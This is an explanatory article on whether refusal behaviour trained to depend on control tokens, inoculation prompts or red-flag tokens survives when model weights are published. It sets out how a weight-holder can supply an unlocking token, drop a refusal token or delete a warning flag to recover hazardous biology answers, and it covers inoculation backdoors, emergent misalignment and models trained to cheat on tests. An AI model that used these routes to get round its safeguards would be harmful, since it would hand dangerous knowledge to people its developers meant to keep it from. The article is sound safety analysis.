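# Whether safety behaviour conditioned on control tokens survives open release of model weights

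## What is a control token, and what changes when the weights are public?

A control token is a token or fixed string placed in a language model's text to select which of several trained behaviours the model shows. Developers use control tokens to switch step-by-step reasoning on and off, for example. Some researchers also use them for safety. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests in one condition and answer them in another, and the developer decides which condition applies. This arrangement depends on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone with a copy can run it and choose the condition.

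In *Mark, Don't Erase*, for example, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) of NAVER AI Lab trained Qwen2.5-14B with a method they call Token Inoculation. They then asked it a multiple-choice question about what might make a bacterium more harmful. When served normally, the model replied that it could not select an answer to a question about biological threats. The same weights produced the letter of the correct answer when the only change to the input was one extra token at the start of the reply.

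### How text reaches the model

A language model takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, each with its own number. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and looks up their numbers. The model uses each number to look up an embedding, a row of learned values that represents the token in all later computation.

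Special tokens are vocabulary entries that match no ordinary text. Developers add them to mark structure. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. A new special token means nothing to a model before training, but it needs a starting embedding. For Qwen2.5, Lee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the 14 existing special tokens. For Llama 3.1-8B, they averaged the embeddings of eight ordinary words, including "virus", "toxin" and "pandemic". The trained embedding is part of the weights, so a developer who publishes the weights also publishes the embedding.

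A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens. The chat template is the recipe that turns a list of messages into that sequence, with markers to show whose turn it is. The system prompt is text, usually at the beginning, that tells the model how to act. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, compares two models that share the same Mistral-7B base and use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers would make either one perform drastically worse. (The guide calls these turn markers control tokens as well. The sense that matters for safety is narrower: a token that selects between trained behaviours.)

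The serving stack is the software around a model that assembles its input, including special tokens, and passes on its output. The tokenizer, the template and the system prompt are all part of it. Developers usually publish a tokenizer and a template with the weights, but these are plain files that anyone can edit.

Published models already carry control tokens that their users are meant to set. In DeepSeek's V3.1, the token right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn decides whether the model reasons at length first or answers at once. DeepSeek reports that the same weights score 93.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with reasoning and 66.3% without it. According to the *DeepSeek V3.1* guide for vLLM, a widely used serving program, the operator names the template file when starting the server and chooses the mode with a parameter in each request. OpenAI's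 gpt-oss gets a similar effect from a line of ordinary text in the system message, "Reasoning: high". Nobody counts this as a security failure, because users are supposed to choose the mode. Token Inoculation also puts its token at the start of the reply, as DeepSeek does, and relies on the same mechanism.

### The token as a variable

Let x be the request, c the control token and y the reply. Training produces a distribution p(y | x, c), the probability of each reply given the request and the token. The notation c = ∅ means there is no control token, so p(y | x, ∅) is the model's default behaviour. For a hazardous question, Token Inoculation trains the model so that p(y | x, ∅) puts most of its probability on refusals, while p(y | x, c) with the token present puts most of its probability on answers. Other methods attach the safe behaviour to the token, so leaving the token out changes the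 reply.

What a user receives also depends on which token the serving stack supplies. If q(c | x) is the probability that the stack supplies c for request x, the user faces

P(y | x) = Σ_c q(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Training determines p, and whoever serves the model sets q. A developer that runs the model itself can keep q at zero for the token that unlocks hazardous answers, or raise it for a few vetted customers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, so everyone gets the p that training produced and each person who runs a copy sets q.

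### Who writes which part of the input

Most people reach a large model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's machines. They write the question and often a system prompt, and the developer's serving stack adds the turn markers and any tokens placed at the start of the reply. Lee and colleagues assume this setting, in which the provider controls the serving stack and the tokenizer, and an attacker sees only the output and the scores for each output token.

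An API caller can still type the characters of a special token into a question, but the tokenizer determines whether the model receives them as that token. PyTorch's published source code for one tokenizer sets it to encode any such string as ordinary text. In the forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, a user of OpenAI's API reports that callers cannot add their own special tokens and that OpenAI's endpoints leave most of the existing ones unencoded, though this is not an official statement from the company. The token's position also matters. When Lee and colleagues appended the token to the user's question and let it through intact, the refusal rate on hazardous biology questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8%. When the tokenizer broke it into five ordinary pieces, the rate was 97.3%. Appending the token therefore did not reduce refusals, but they did not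 report a determined search for other strings with the same effect as the token.

Prefilling, a common interface feature that lets the caller write the first words of the reply, weakens this separation because it gives the caller access to the position where the token works. A developer who offers it has to rely on the tokenizer alone to maintain the separation.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads example conversations, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The customer never holds the weights, and the developer's stack still sets c. But fine-tuning can change p itself, including the default behaviour p(y | x, ∅), so the model may stop refusing without the token even if the developer still controls it. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model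 Risk Management* that several research groups have elicited harmful behaviour through such services.

A weight-holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights and runs the serving stack. This includes both a company that hosts a downloaded model for its customers and a thief with a stolen file. According to OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss, people who use the models through a provider need not think about the message format, while people who build their own inference software produce it themselves, using OpenAI's recommended library or their own code. A weight-holder can therefore put any token anywhere. They can also write the start of a reply and have the model continue it, and Hugging Face documents a standard setting for this. Deleting the control token's name from the published tokenizer would offer little protection, because the token's embedding would still be in the weights and a weight-holder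 could pass in its number directly.

| | Ordinary API use | API use with fine-tuning | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request (x) | Caller | Caller | Weight-holder |
| System prompt | Caller, within the developer's limits | Caller, within the developer's limits | Weight-holder |
| Turn markers and start of the reply | Developer, unless it offers prefilling | Developer, unless it offers prefilling | Weight-holder |
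| Control token (c) | Developer | Developer | Weight-holder |
| Further training | Developer | Customer supplies data, developer trains | Weight-holder |
| Filters on input and output | Developer | Developer | Weight-holder, who can remove them |

Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who hold the weights from their threat model. They write that an open-weight release would need further defences that act on the weights themselves.

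Publishing the weights also removes the developer's usual fallbacks. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable external filters, that nobody can monitor use centrally, and that a release cannot be undone. In their example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Similarly, if a control token's name leaks from a closed service, the developer can change the serving stack that day, but if the weights are public, it cannot change the copies already on other people's machines.

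### Training after release

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of text, such as conversations in the chat format. Most models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model.

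Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data that is not intended to affect safety, for instance to adapt a model to legal or medical documents. It can still weaken safety. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, describe training on custom datasets as the standard way to adapt a model and cite evidence that it can significantly degrade safety. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore behaviour that the developer suppressed or removed. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

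Researchers usually express the damage as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils in a test. This rate depends on what counts as fulfilling a request. In their multiple-choice tests, Lee and colleagues scored a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 16 set phrases, such as "cannot provide". For open-ended answers, they added a second language model as judge. With a conditioned model, the rate also depends on c. A test that never supplies the token measures only the default behaviour, which is most of what a closed provider needs to know but is of little help in deciding whether to release the weights.

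### Two meanings of "survives"

Whether conditioned behaviour survives release is two questions, which can have opposite answers. The first is whether the learned link between the token and the behaviour persists through copying and further training. The second is whether that link still keeps anyone from getting a harmful answer.

Releasing the weights does not change them, so the link between the control token and the model's behaviour is fully intact on the day of release. An intact link undermines protection because it lets anyone with the weights get the hazardous answer by adding one token, and this works more reliably the better the training worked. If later fine-tuning removes the link, the model might refuse with or without the token, or it might answer in both cases.

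How much the default protects people also depends on who runs the model. A firm that downloads it to build a homework helper will probably run it in its default condition, so pupils will get the refusals that the developer trained, as long as the firm's own fine-tuning doesn't change them. The default gives no protection against someone who has the weights, knows about the token and wants the hazardous answers.

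A model may not show a behaviour even though the developer has not removed it. The behaviour is merely not shown if p(y | x, ∅) is low but some other input brings it out. It is removed if the weights can no longer produce it without substantial retraining, which means that p(y | x, c) has to be low for every c, and for every other input a weight-holder might devise. Running the model in its default condition is enough to check that it does not show the behaviour there, but no finite set of tests can fully establish removal, because removal is a claim about all possible inputs and some amount of training. Token Inoculation is designed to suppress hazardous behaviour without removing it. Lee and colleagues keep the hazardous knowledge in the model because they find that the model then refuses more selectively and turns away fewer harmless biology questions.

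Removal is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as "substantial". They estimate that even an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a substantial attack may require little money at present prices. A safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) can rely on a model merely not showing a behaviour only if someone trustworthy controls c.

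## How is safety behaviour tied to a control token in training?

Developers tie a behaviour to a control token through conditional training. They label pieces of training text with tokens, and the model learns a separate output distribution p(y | x, c) for each label c. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique to 2016 work on machine translation and to a 2019 language model that learned to vary its style and content according to short "control codes".

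For an open-weight release, the safety methods differ mainly in what a weight-holder has to do to lose the protection. Some attach safe behaviour to a token, so omitting the token is enough, and this can happen by accident, for instance if a chat template leaves it out. Others attach unsafe behaviour to a token, which the weight-holder has to know or find and then supply. In a third group, the model produces a token to warn that its output is harmful, and the weight-holder only has to ignore the warning.

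### Tokens that call up safe behaviour

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted a model to learn from web text, including its offensive parts, without imitating those parts. Deleting the offensive text before training would have been simpler, but they argued that heavy filtering makes models less capable and can make them less robust. They kept the text and labelled it:

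1. They split each document into segments, which were sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code.
2. An automatic scorer, the reward model, rated how acceptable each segment was.
3. They put a "good" token before every segment that scored at or above a threshold, and a "bad" token before the others.
4. They trained the model from scratch to predict the labelled text, tokens included.
5. To generate text, they gave the model a "good" token and let it continue.

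Step 4 maximises log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ), where sᵢ is a segment and cᵢ is its control token. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, as earlier work had done.

The experiments covered three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. A toxicity classifier scored the segments for the first task, and programs that detect personal data or style errors scored them for the other two. For personal data and code the threshold was zero, so any segment with a detected violation got the "bad" token.

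On the toxicity task, generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. On the personal information task, a model trained with labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, better than the 0.0018 of a model that had ordinary pretraining for the first half and labels only for the second. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted text on every task, but on two of the three it reduced capability more than any other method.

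The researchers also used another language model to write prompts intended to provoke bad output, over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained model still scored up to ten times better than an ordinary one, although its score worsened with every round and had not levelled off by the tenth. In all these attacks, the researchers put the "good" token in front of the hostile prompt and blocked the "bad" token. The result therefore applies to an attacker who writes the prompt while someone else sets the token, and is little evidence of how the model would behave for someone who has its weights.

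The models in these older experiments had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and could only continue text. Korbak and colleagues mention one early successor, Google's PaLM 2, which was trained with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data and got good results on toxicity.

Refusal tokens apply the same idea to chat models. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on conversations with a "refuse" token at the start of each refusal and a "respond" token at the start of every other reply. Their main dataset had about 10,000 refusals, plus about 1,000 contrast examples, which are questions that resemble ones the model should refuse but are fine to answer. The trained model begins each reply with one of the two tokens, and the rest of the reply usually matches the token.

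The developer can now adjust the refusal rate without more training. Before the reply starts, the model assigns a probability to "refuse". The serving stack compares it with a threshold T between 0 and 1 and sets the token accordingly:

q(refuse | x) = 1 if p(refuse | x) > T, and 0 otherwise.

A low threshold T makes the model refuse more often, including on harmless questions, and a high T makes it refuse less. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model answers that H. G. Wells wrote it, which the paper counts as a refusal because it corrects a false premise. With a high threshold, the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each of five reasons to refuse, of which safety is one. They could reduce one type of refusal by suppressing its token.

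Anyone who holds the weights can set the threshold T to 1, so that the "refuse" token never appears, or write "respond" at the start of the reply themselves. Jain and colleagues would not regard either as an attack, since they present the threshold as a setting for developers and users to adjust. They also warn that the reply may not match the token. "Respond" therefore makes an answer likely but not certain, and a model with other safety training might still refuse after it. Because the token and the reply can differ, they had a second language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. Its judgments agreed with their own labels on about 91% of a sample of 150 replies.

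### What the model does when nobody supplies a token

The default behaviour of a conditionally trained model depends on whether the model learned to predict the token as well as the text that follows it. Training works by reducing a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. Korbak and colleagues counted the control tokens in the loss, and so the model can generate them. Given a request x, it generates the token c and then the reply y with probability p(c | x) · p(y | x, c). Someone who sees only the reply therefore receives it with probability

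p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

The sum covers "good", "bad" and the case in which the model starts without a token. It has the same form as the earlier formula for what a user receives, but uses the model's own p(c | x) instead of the q(c | x) set by the serving stack. When no token is supplied, the default is a blend of all the trained behaviours, with weights that depend on the request.

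To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model produces offensive text 40% of the time after "bad" and 1% of the time after "good". For a bland request, it might generate "bad" with probability 0.05, so the default rate of offensive text is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. For an abusive request, "bad" might have probability 0.8, which raises the default rate to about 32%, so the default is weakest on the requests where protection matters most. A serving stack that always supplies "good" keeps both rates at 1%.

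Good and bad segments together make up the original training text, in the original proportions. If the model predicted that text perfectly, its default blend would match what ordinary pretraining learns from the same text without labels. In the toxicity experiment, the default score would then be near 0.0141, so omitting the token would undo nearly all of the improvement. This score is a prediction from the formula, because the scores that Korbak and colleagues report for conditional training come from text that began with "good".

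Blocking the control tokens does not make the model safe by default. Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tokens to zero while generating text for the toxicity and personal-information tasks. If a weight-holder keeps that block but leaves out the opening "good" token, the model generates text with no control token, which is the condition p(y | x, ∅). It learned this condition from the 1% of sentences that the researchers left unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. These sentences were picked at random, so they contain the usual mixture of good and bad text.

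A refusal-token model also has its tokens in the loss, but its default is much safer because its training data are different. In Jain and colleagues' data, questions that deserve a refusal come with refusals, so p(refuse | x) is high for those questions and the blend consists mostly of refusals. When tokens are in the loss, then, the default roughly reproduces the training data without the labels. A model trained on raw web text will imitate the web, while one trained on curated conversations will behave as the curators intended.

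The developer can instead exclude the token from the loss. The token still affects what the model learns to say next, but the model isn't trained to predict the token itself. For a newly added token, p(c | x) then stays close to zero, so the sum reduces to a single term and the default is p(y | x, ∅). "No token" is now a separate condition, which the developer trains on examples without a token (refusals, in Token Inoculation), so the default can be far safer than the behaviour the token triggers.

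A third possibility is that every training example carries the label, so none shows the model what to do without it. Its default behaviour then depends on how far the training generalises to unlabelled inputs.

### Prompts that call up unsafe behaviour

Inoculation prompting relies on that last possibility, using an ordinary sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour as the condition. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add the sentence to the training examples as a system prompt, fine-tune as usual, and leave it out when the model is in use. Wichers and colleagues published the technique in the same month through the Anthropic Fellows Program. In one of their cases, where a model learns to cheat on programming tests, they added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt and then used the model with normal prompts.

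In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits and carried them into unrelated conversations. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were Spanish and half French, and only the Spanish half carried the prompt. The resulting model answered in French. This experiment included training examples without the prompt, the French answers, whereas the inoculated training data in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment had none.

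The more important application is to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread on three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, so they had learned the narrow habit but much less of the general malice.

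An inoculation prompt also gives less protection than a secret token would, because it consists of ordinary words. Anyone who can set the system prompt through an API can type it, even without the weights. The caller does not need to guess the exact sentence. Tan and colleagues report that test-time prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, although this prompt did not appear in training and contained no request for malice. They describe the result as mysterious.

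How much someone with the weights gains by supplying the training prompt depends on why inoculation works. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising. An instruction to be evil already makes evil replies likely, so training on them changes the model's general character less. If this is right, the model has learned little of the trait, and supplying the prompt would produce little beyond what the original model would have done if asked. Alternatively, the model may learn the trait fully but only in the presence of the prompt. The prompt would then be a control token in the full sense, and supplying it would bring out the trait.

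Tan and colleagues have good evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. Replacing the sentence with a meaningless trigger string did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaw. They also taught a small model to write in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

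Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, showed that a prompt's meaning only partly explains the effect of inoculation. A model can tie a behaviour to any fixed pattern in its training data, even an unrelated one, which they call conditionalization. To test for it, they repeated seven setups from the two original papers and, in some runs, replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus or honey. In five setups, training with these sentences and leaving them out at test time also suppressed some traits, sometimes about as well as real inoculation. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, the irrelevant sentences made the habits spread more, and the results for one coding setup were inconclusive.

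They then varied the wording of the inoculation prompt. If a model ties its behaviour to one fixed sentence, training with thousands of paraphrases should weaken that link. In one setup, they trained a model to answer in French, which they wanted, and in a playful tone, which they did not want. A single fixed prompt suppressed both traits. With thousands of paraphrases, most of the French came back and the playfulness rose only slightly. In most other setups, the unwanted trait came back along with the wanted one.

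Riché and Warncke caution that they used small models with one random seed for each data point, and that they cannot say how much of the effect is plain conditioning. They think that inoculation, when it works well, is mostly genuine. They also observed that a model can tie behaviour to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a system prompt, even when the prompt is empty. A developer can therefore create a conditioned behaviour without intending to, and someone who has the weights and changes the chat template can switch it on or off without noticing.

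In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious replies and had a second model rate the result for "evil" from 0 to 100. The unprotected model scored 91.7. Training with prompts sampled from a set of three inoculation sentences reduced this to 31.6. Random sentences and neutral instructions barely helped, leaving 97% and 95% of the unprotected score, which suggests that an arbitrary pattern is not usually enough. But when Grant and colleagues tested the models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining malice disappeared, and it also dropped for several models trained with off-topic prompts. They conclude that the protection depends partly on the training context, which they see as consistent with Riché and Warncke's findings. A developer who tests with an unfamiliar system prompt will therefore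 see better protection than someone who has the weights and restores the original prompt.

Grant and colleagues also measured whether training pushes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, towards an "evil" persona. They identified a direction in the activations that corresponds to the persona and compared it with the direction in which the gradient would push them, where 1 means exact alignment and 0 means none. Without protection the alignment was 0.0122, a small but consistent push towards the persona. With inoculation prompts in the input it was 0.0023, and with neutral prompts 0.0145. Inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the malicious examples from 3.703 to 3.358, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. This fits the idea that inoculation prompts make the examples less surprising.

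The smaller push along the "evil" direction does not fully explain the protection. In shorter training runs, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient that points along this direction. An unprotected model still became malicious, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 without the deletion. An inoculated model stayed safe, scoring 1.1 compared with 1.2. Something else must make inoculation work, and the researchers leave the full mechanism open.

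Their results also show limits to what inoculation can do for a model that already has the trait. When they continued training a strongly malicious model on more malicious data, the three-sentence set lowered its score by only 0.7 points compared with no protection. A single fixed sentence did better on a moderately malicious model, lowering its score from 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points. Inoculation therefore mostly stops a model from picking up a trait during the training where it is used. It is unlikely to do much about hazardous abilities acquired in pretraining.

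Other work from 2026 supports a mixed explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present at test time. A model that had fully learned the trait and only hidden it behind the prompt would not keep this protection when the prompt was present. But Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, find that inoculation leaves backdoors, so prompts that do not directly ask for the trait can still produce it. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, treat this as a problem to fix with further training. For a release decision, these backdoors matter more than the average reduction, because anyone with the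 weights can try as many prompts as they like.

### Tokens the model produces as a warning

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a model to output a red flag token when its reply is harmful. The token can appear at any point in the reply, and the provider's serving stack withholds the reply if it detects the token. This is useful when an attacker has already got past the model's refusals, for example by prefilling the first words of a compliant answer.

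The training data consist of harmful requests with harmful replies, and harmless conversations. For each harmful reply, the method picks a random position i and inserts the flag there. Training then reduces a weighted sum of three terms:

L = α₁ · L_flag + α₂ · D_after + α₃ · D_benign.

- L_flag is −Σ log p(flag | x, y₍<j₎), summed over positions j in the harmful reply up to and including i, where y₍<j₎ is the reply before position j. It is small when the model assigns the flag a high probability at those positions. For two of the three models, the sum starts a little way into the reply, so that the model does not learn to flag every suspicious question before answering.
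- D_after measures how far the model's predictions after the flag have moved from what the original model would predict without it. Reducing it keeps the rest of the reply as it was.
- D_benign makes the same comparison on harmless conversations, so that the model's ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible.

Xhonneux and colleagues applied this method to versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral and Phi-3.5 that already had standard safety training. The software running the model checked the flag's probability at each step and counted the reply as caught if that probability passed 0.001 for Llama and Phi or 0.01 for Mistral, so the model did not have to generate the flag. On 159 harmful requests, refusals and flags together stopped nearly all prefilling attacks and nearly all attacks that sampled up to 16 replies to find one that complied. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

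None of this restrains someone who has the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues do not consider the method applicable in that case, because "a harmful continuation can be used whether it is flagged or not". The training objective makes this almost inevitable. D_after trains the model to continue after the flag just as it would have without it, so p(y | x, c) is close to p(y | x, ∅) by design. An attacker with the weights can delete the single flag token and keep the rest of the answer, or set the flag's probability to zero so that it never appears.

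Xhonneux and colleagues still ran two attacks that need access to the model's internals, as a stress test. One removes the direction in the activations that produces refusals. After this attack, Llama kept producing the flag, but Mistral and Phi did not do so reliably. The other attack optimises artificial input embeddings, and it produced coherent harmful replies from Mistral. Even the Llama result offers no protection for an open-weight release, because a flag has an effect only if someone acts on it.

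The method can help a provider that sells fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training for Llama as a separate set of weight changes. When they added those changes back after an attack that fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples, the model recovered much of its ability to flag harmful replies. A provider can do this because it still holds the customer's copy of the model.

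## What does the model do when the weight-holder sets the token?

In the published tests, a model given its unlocking token answers hazardous questions about as well as it did before anyone tried to protect it. Lee and colleagues measured this for Token Inoculation on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Si, Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a separate "magic token" for each of three kinds of reply (*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, 2025). Both groups supplied the token themselves, as a provider would for a trusted customer. A weight-holder who gives the same token to the same weights samples from the same distribution p(y | x, c), so the results apply directly to an open-weight release.

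### How Token Inoculation builds two behaviours

Lee and colleagues designed the method for dual-use knowledge, such as facts that can help someone develop either a vaccine or a biological weapon. They object that refusal training makes models refuse harmless questions, that unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) damages related knowledge, and that filtering the training data discards useful material. Their method keeps the knowledge in the model and trains the model to withhold it by default.

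Training starts from a finished chat model and has two stages. In the first, the model continues pretraining on 10,000 general documents and 5,000 biology documents. The biology documents come from a collection that accompanies WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues place the token in front of every biology sentence that an automatic score rates as hazardous:

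1. They make two lists of keywords, one typical of laboratory work that alters organisms and one typical of clinical medicine, and sample 1,000 sentences that match each list.
2. A small language model converts each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. They subtract the average clinical vector from the average laboratory vector and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction d.
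4. They score each sentence s by the dot product e(s) · d, where e(s) is its vector, and mark the sentence if the score is at least 0.15.

This rule marks 40.5% of the biology sentences. It measures how much a sentence resembles laboratory work, which is only loosely related to danger. The paper prints one marked document in full, a report on an experimental treatment for multiple sclerosis, and one marked sentence in it is about two people holding a patent. Lee and colleagues accept that the rule tags harmless passages. They say that a language model judging each sentence would probably do better but would take too much compute to run on a whole pretraining corpus.

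The second stage is fine-tuning on questions and answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the hazardous biology texts. In the training data, the token comes directly before each answer letter. Another 500 examples repeat some of these questions without the token and pair them with a refusal. About 7,000 general examples preserve the model's other abilities. Both stages exclude the token from the loss, so the model learns to respond to the token but not to write it.

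When Lee and colleagues left the marks out of the first stage and kept the second stage unchanged, the default model still answered many hazardous questions. The share of sentences they marked also affected its scores. With 25% marked, the default model still got 40.7% of WMDP's hazardous biology questions right. With 40.5% marked, it got 17.9% of them right and scored 48.2% on ordinary virology questions, compared with 53.6% for the original model. With 86% marked, those scores fell to 4.1% and 24.3%.

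### The comparison with other methods

Lee and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives. Four are forms of unlearning. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, gradient ascent trains the model to predict that text badly, and NPO and SimNPO train it to make hazardous answers less likely. The other two are ordinary refusal training and DPO, which here teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" on hazardous questions.

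To rank the methods, they combined safety and usefulness in one number. Let h be the share of hazardous questions the treated model gets right and b its score on harmless questions from a neighbouring field, with h₀ and b₀ for the original model. Then

S = max(0, 1 − h/h₀), U = b/b₀, and the combined score is 2SU/(S + U).

The combined score is the harmonic mean of S and U, so a method that refuses everything gets zero. For Qwen2.5-14B with Token Inoculation, S = 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77. With virology as the neighbouring field, U = 48.2/53.6 = 0.90, which gives a combined score of 0.83. RMU scored 0.69, DPO 0.54 and NPO 0.51. Ordinary refusal training strongly suppressed hazardous answers but roughly halved the virology score. Token Inoculation had similar results in cybersecurity, where the hazardous score fell from 49.5% to 10.9% and the score on ordinary computer-security questions fell from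 83.0% to 69.0%.

This ranking covers only the default behaviour, which is the right comparison for a provider that keeps the weights. If someone else can set the token, h has to be the score with the token present. That score is 80.4%, slightly above the original 79.2%, so S and the combined score are both zero. The other six methods have no such token, although a weight-holder can attack them in other ways.

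### What the token gives back

Lee and colleagues then put the protected models into a chat format and tested them in conditions a provider might face. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model answered correctly, with the percentage it refused in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 (0.0) | 69.8 (2.0) | 75.8 (0.0) |
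| Protected, no token | 10.5 (86.0) | 17.6 (78.1) | 9.9 (85.0) |
| Protected, token typed by the user | 8.2 (88.8) | 0.0 (99.9) | 3.5 (94.9) |
| Protected, token supplied by the serving stack | 80.4 (0.0) | 70.7 (2.3) | 72.9 (0.2) |
| Share recovered | 102% | 102% | 96% |

The last row is a calculation from the rows above it. If a₀ is the original model's score, a_∅ the protected model's score without the token and a_c its score with the token, then

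share recovered = (a_c − a_∅) / (a₀ − a_∅).

A value of 0% would mean the token restores nothing, and 100% would mean it restores everything the default withholds. For Qwen, the calculation is (80.4 − 10.5) / (79.2 − 10.5) = 69.9 / 68.7, or about 102%. Llama also comes to about 102% (53.1 / 52.2), and Phi-4 to about 96% (63.0 / 65.9). A value slightly above 100% is only weak evidence that the protected model contains more knowledge than the original. For Qwen the difference is only 1.2 percentage points, the paper gives no margin of error for these tests, and training on 2,000 similar questions might explain it.

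Qwen's default score of 10.5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options, because the model refuses most questions and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Without the token, Qwen refused 86.0% of the questions. It answered 75% of the remaining 14.0% correctly, close to the original model's 79.2%. The hazardous knowledge is therefore largely intact even in the default condition.

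Setting the token also stops the model from refusing harmless users. On MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, the protected Qwen refused 25.9% of virology questions and 20.4% of general biology questions by default. With the token it refused none, and its virology score rose from 44.6% to 53.6%, the same as the original model's. If the weights were public, a virology student or a company adapting the model for biologists would have an innocent reason to use the token, and instructions for setting it could spread among people with no interest in weapons.

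Typing the token into a question unlocked nothing on any of the three models. Llama overreacted and refused 99.2% of non-science questions as well.

Lee and colleagues tested a further layer of defence, a tokenizer that splits the typed control token into ordinary tokens. With it, Qwen answered 2.3% of the hazardous questions correctly, Llama 0.0% and Phi-4 6.8%. These scores are weak evidence of what a weight-holder can get, because the defence leaves the weights unchanged.

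Measurements inside Qwen suggest how the token lifts the refusals. Lee and colleagues measured which words the model favoured in layer 45 of 48, using the logit, the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Adding the control token lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 5.5 and that of "Cannot" by 4.7, and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. A drop of 5.5 makes a word about 245 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. The token thus appears to suppress refusal and, to a lesser extent, to steer the model towards the hazardous subject. Its effect is not especially specific to hazardous questions, since the shift it caused in the model's internal state was only 18% larger on those than on ordinary ones.

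These results do not contradict the paper's claims, because Lee and colleagues exclude adversaries who hold the weights. Even for a closed service, they call for stronger testing before anyone treats the token as a robust security mechanism, because they tested simple attempts to inject the token but no attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Better refusals, better answers

Lee and colleagues offer a reason for keeping hazardous knowledge in the model: they argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the dangerous material well. They measure precision as

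selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions).

Selectivity is 0 if a model refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. At Qwen's default refusal rates, selectivity against virology questions is 1 − 25.9/86.0, or about 0.70.

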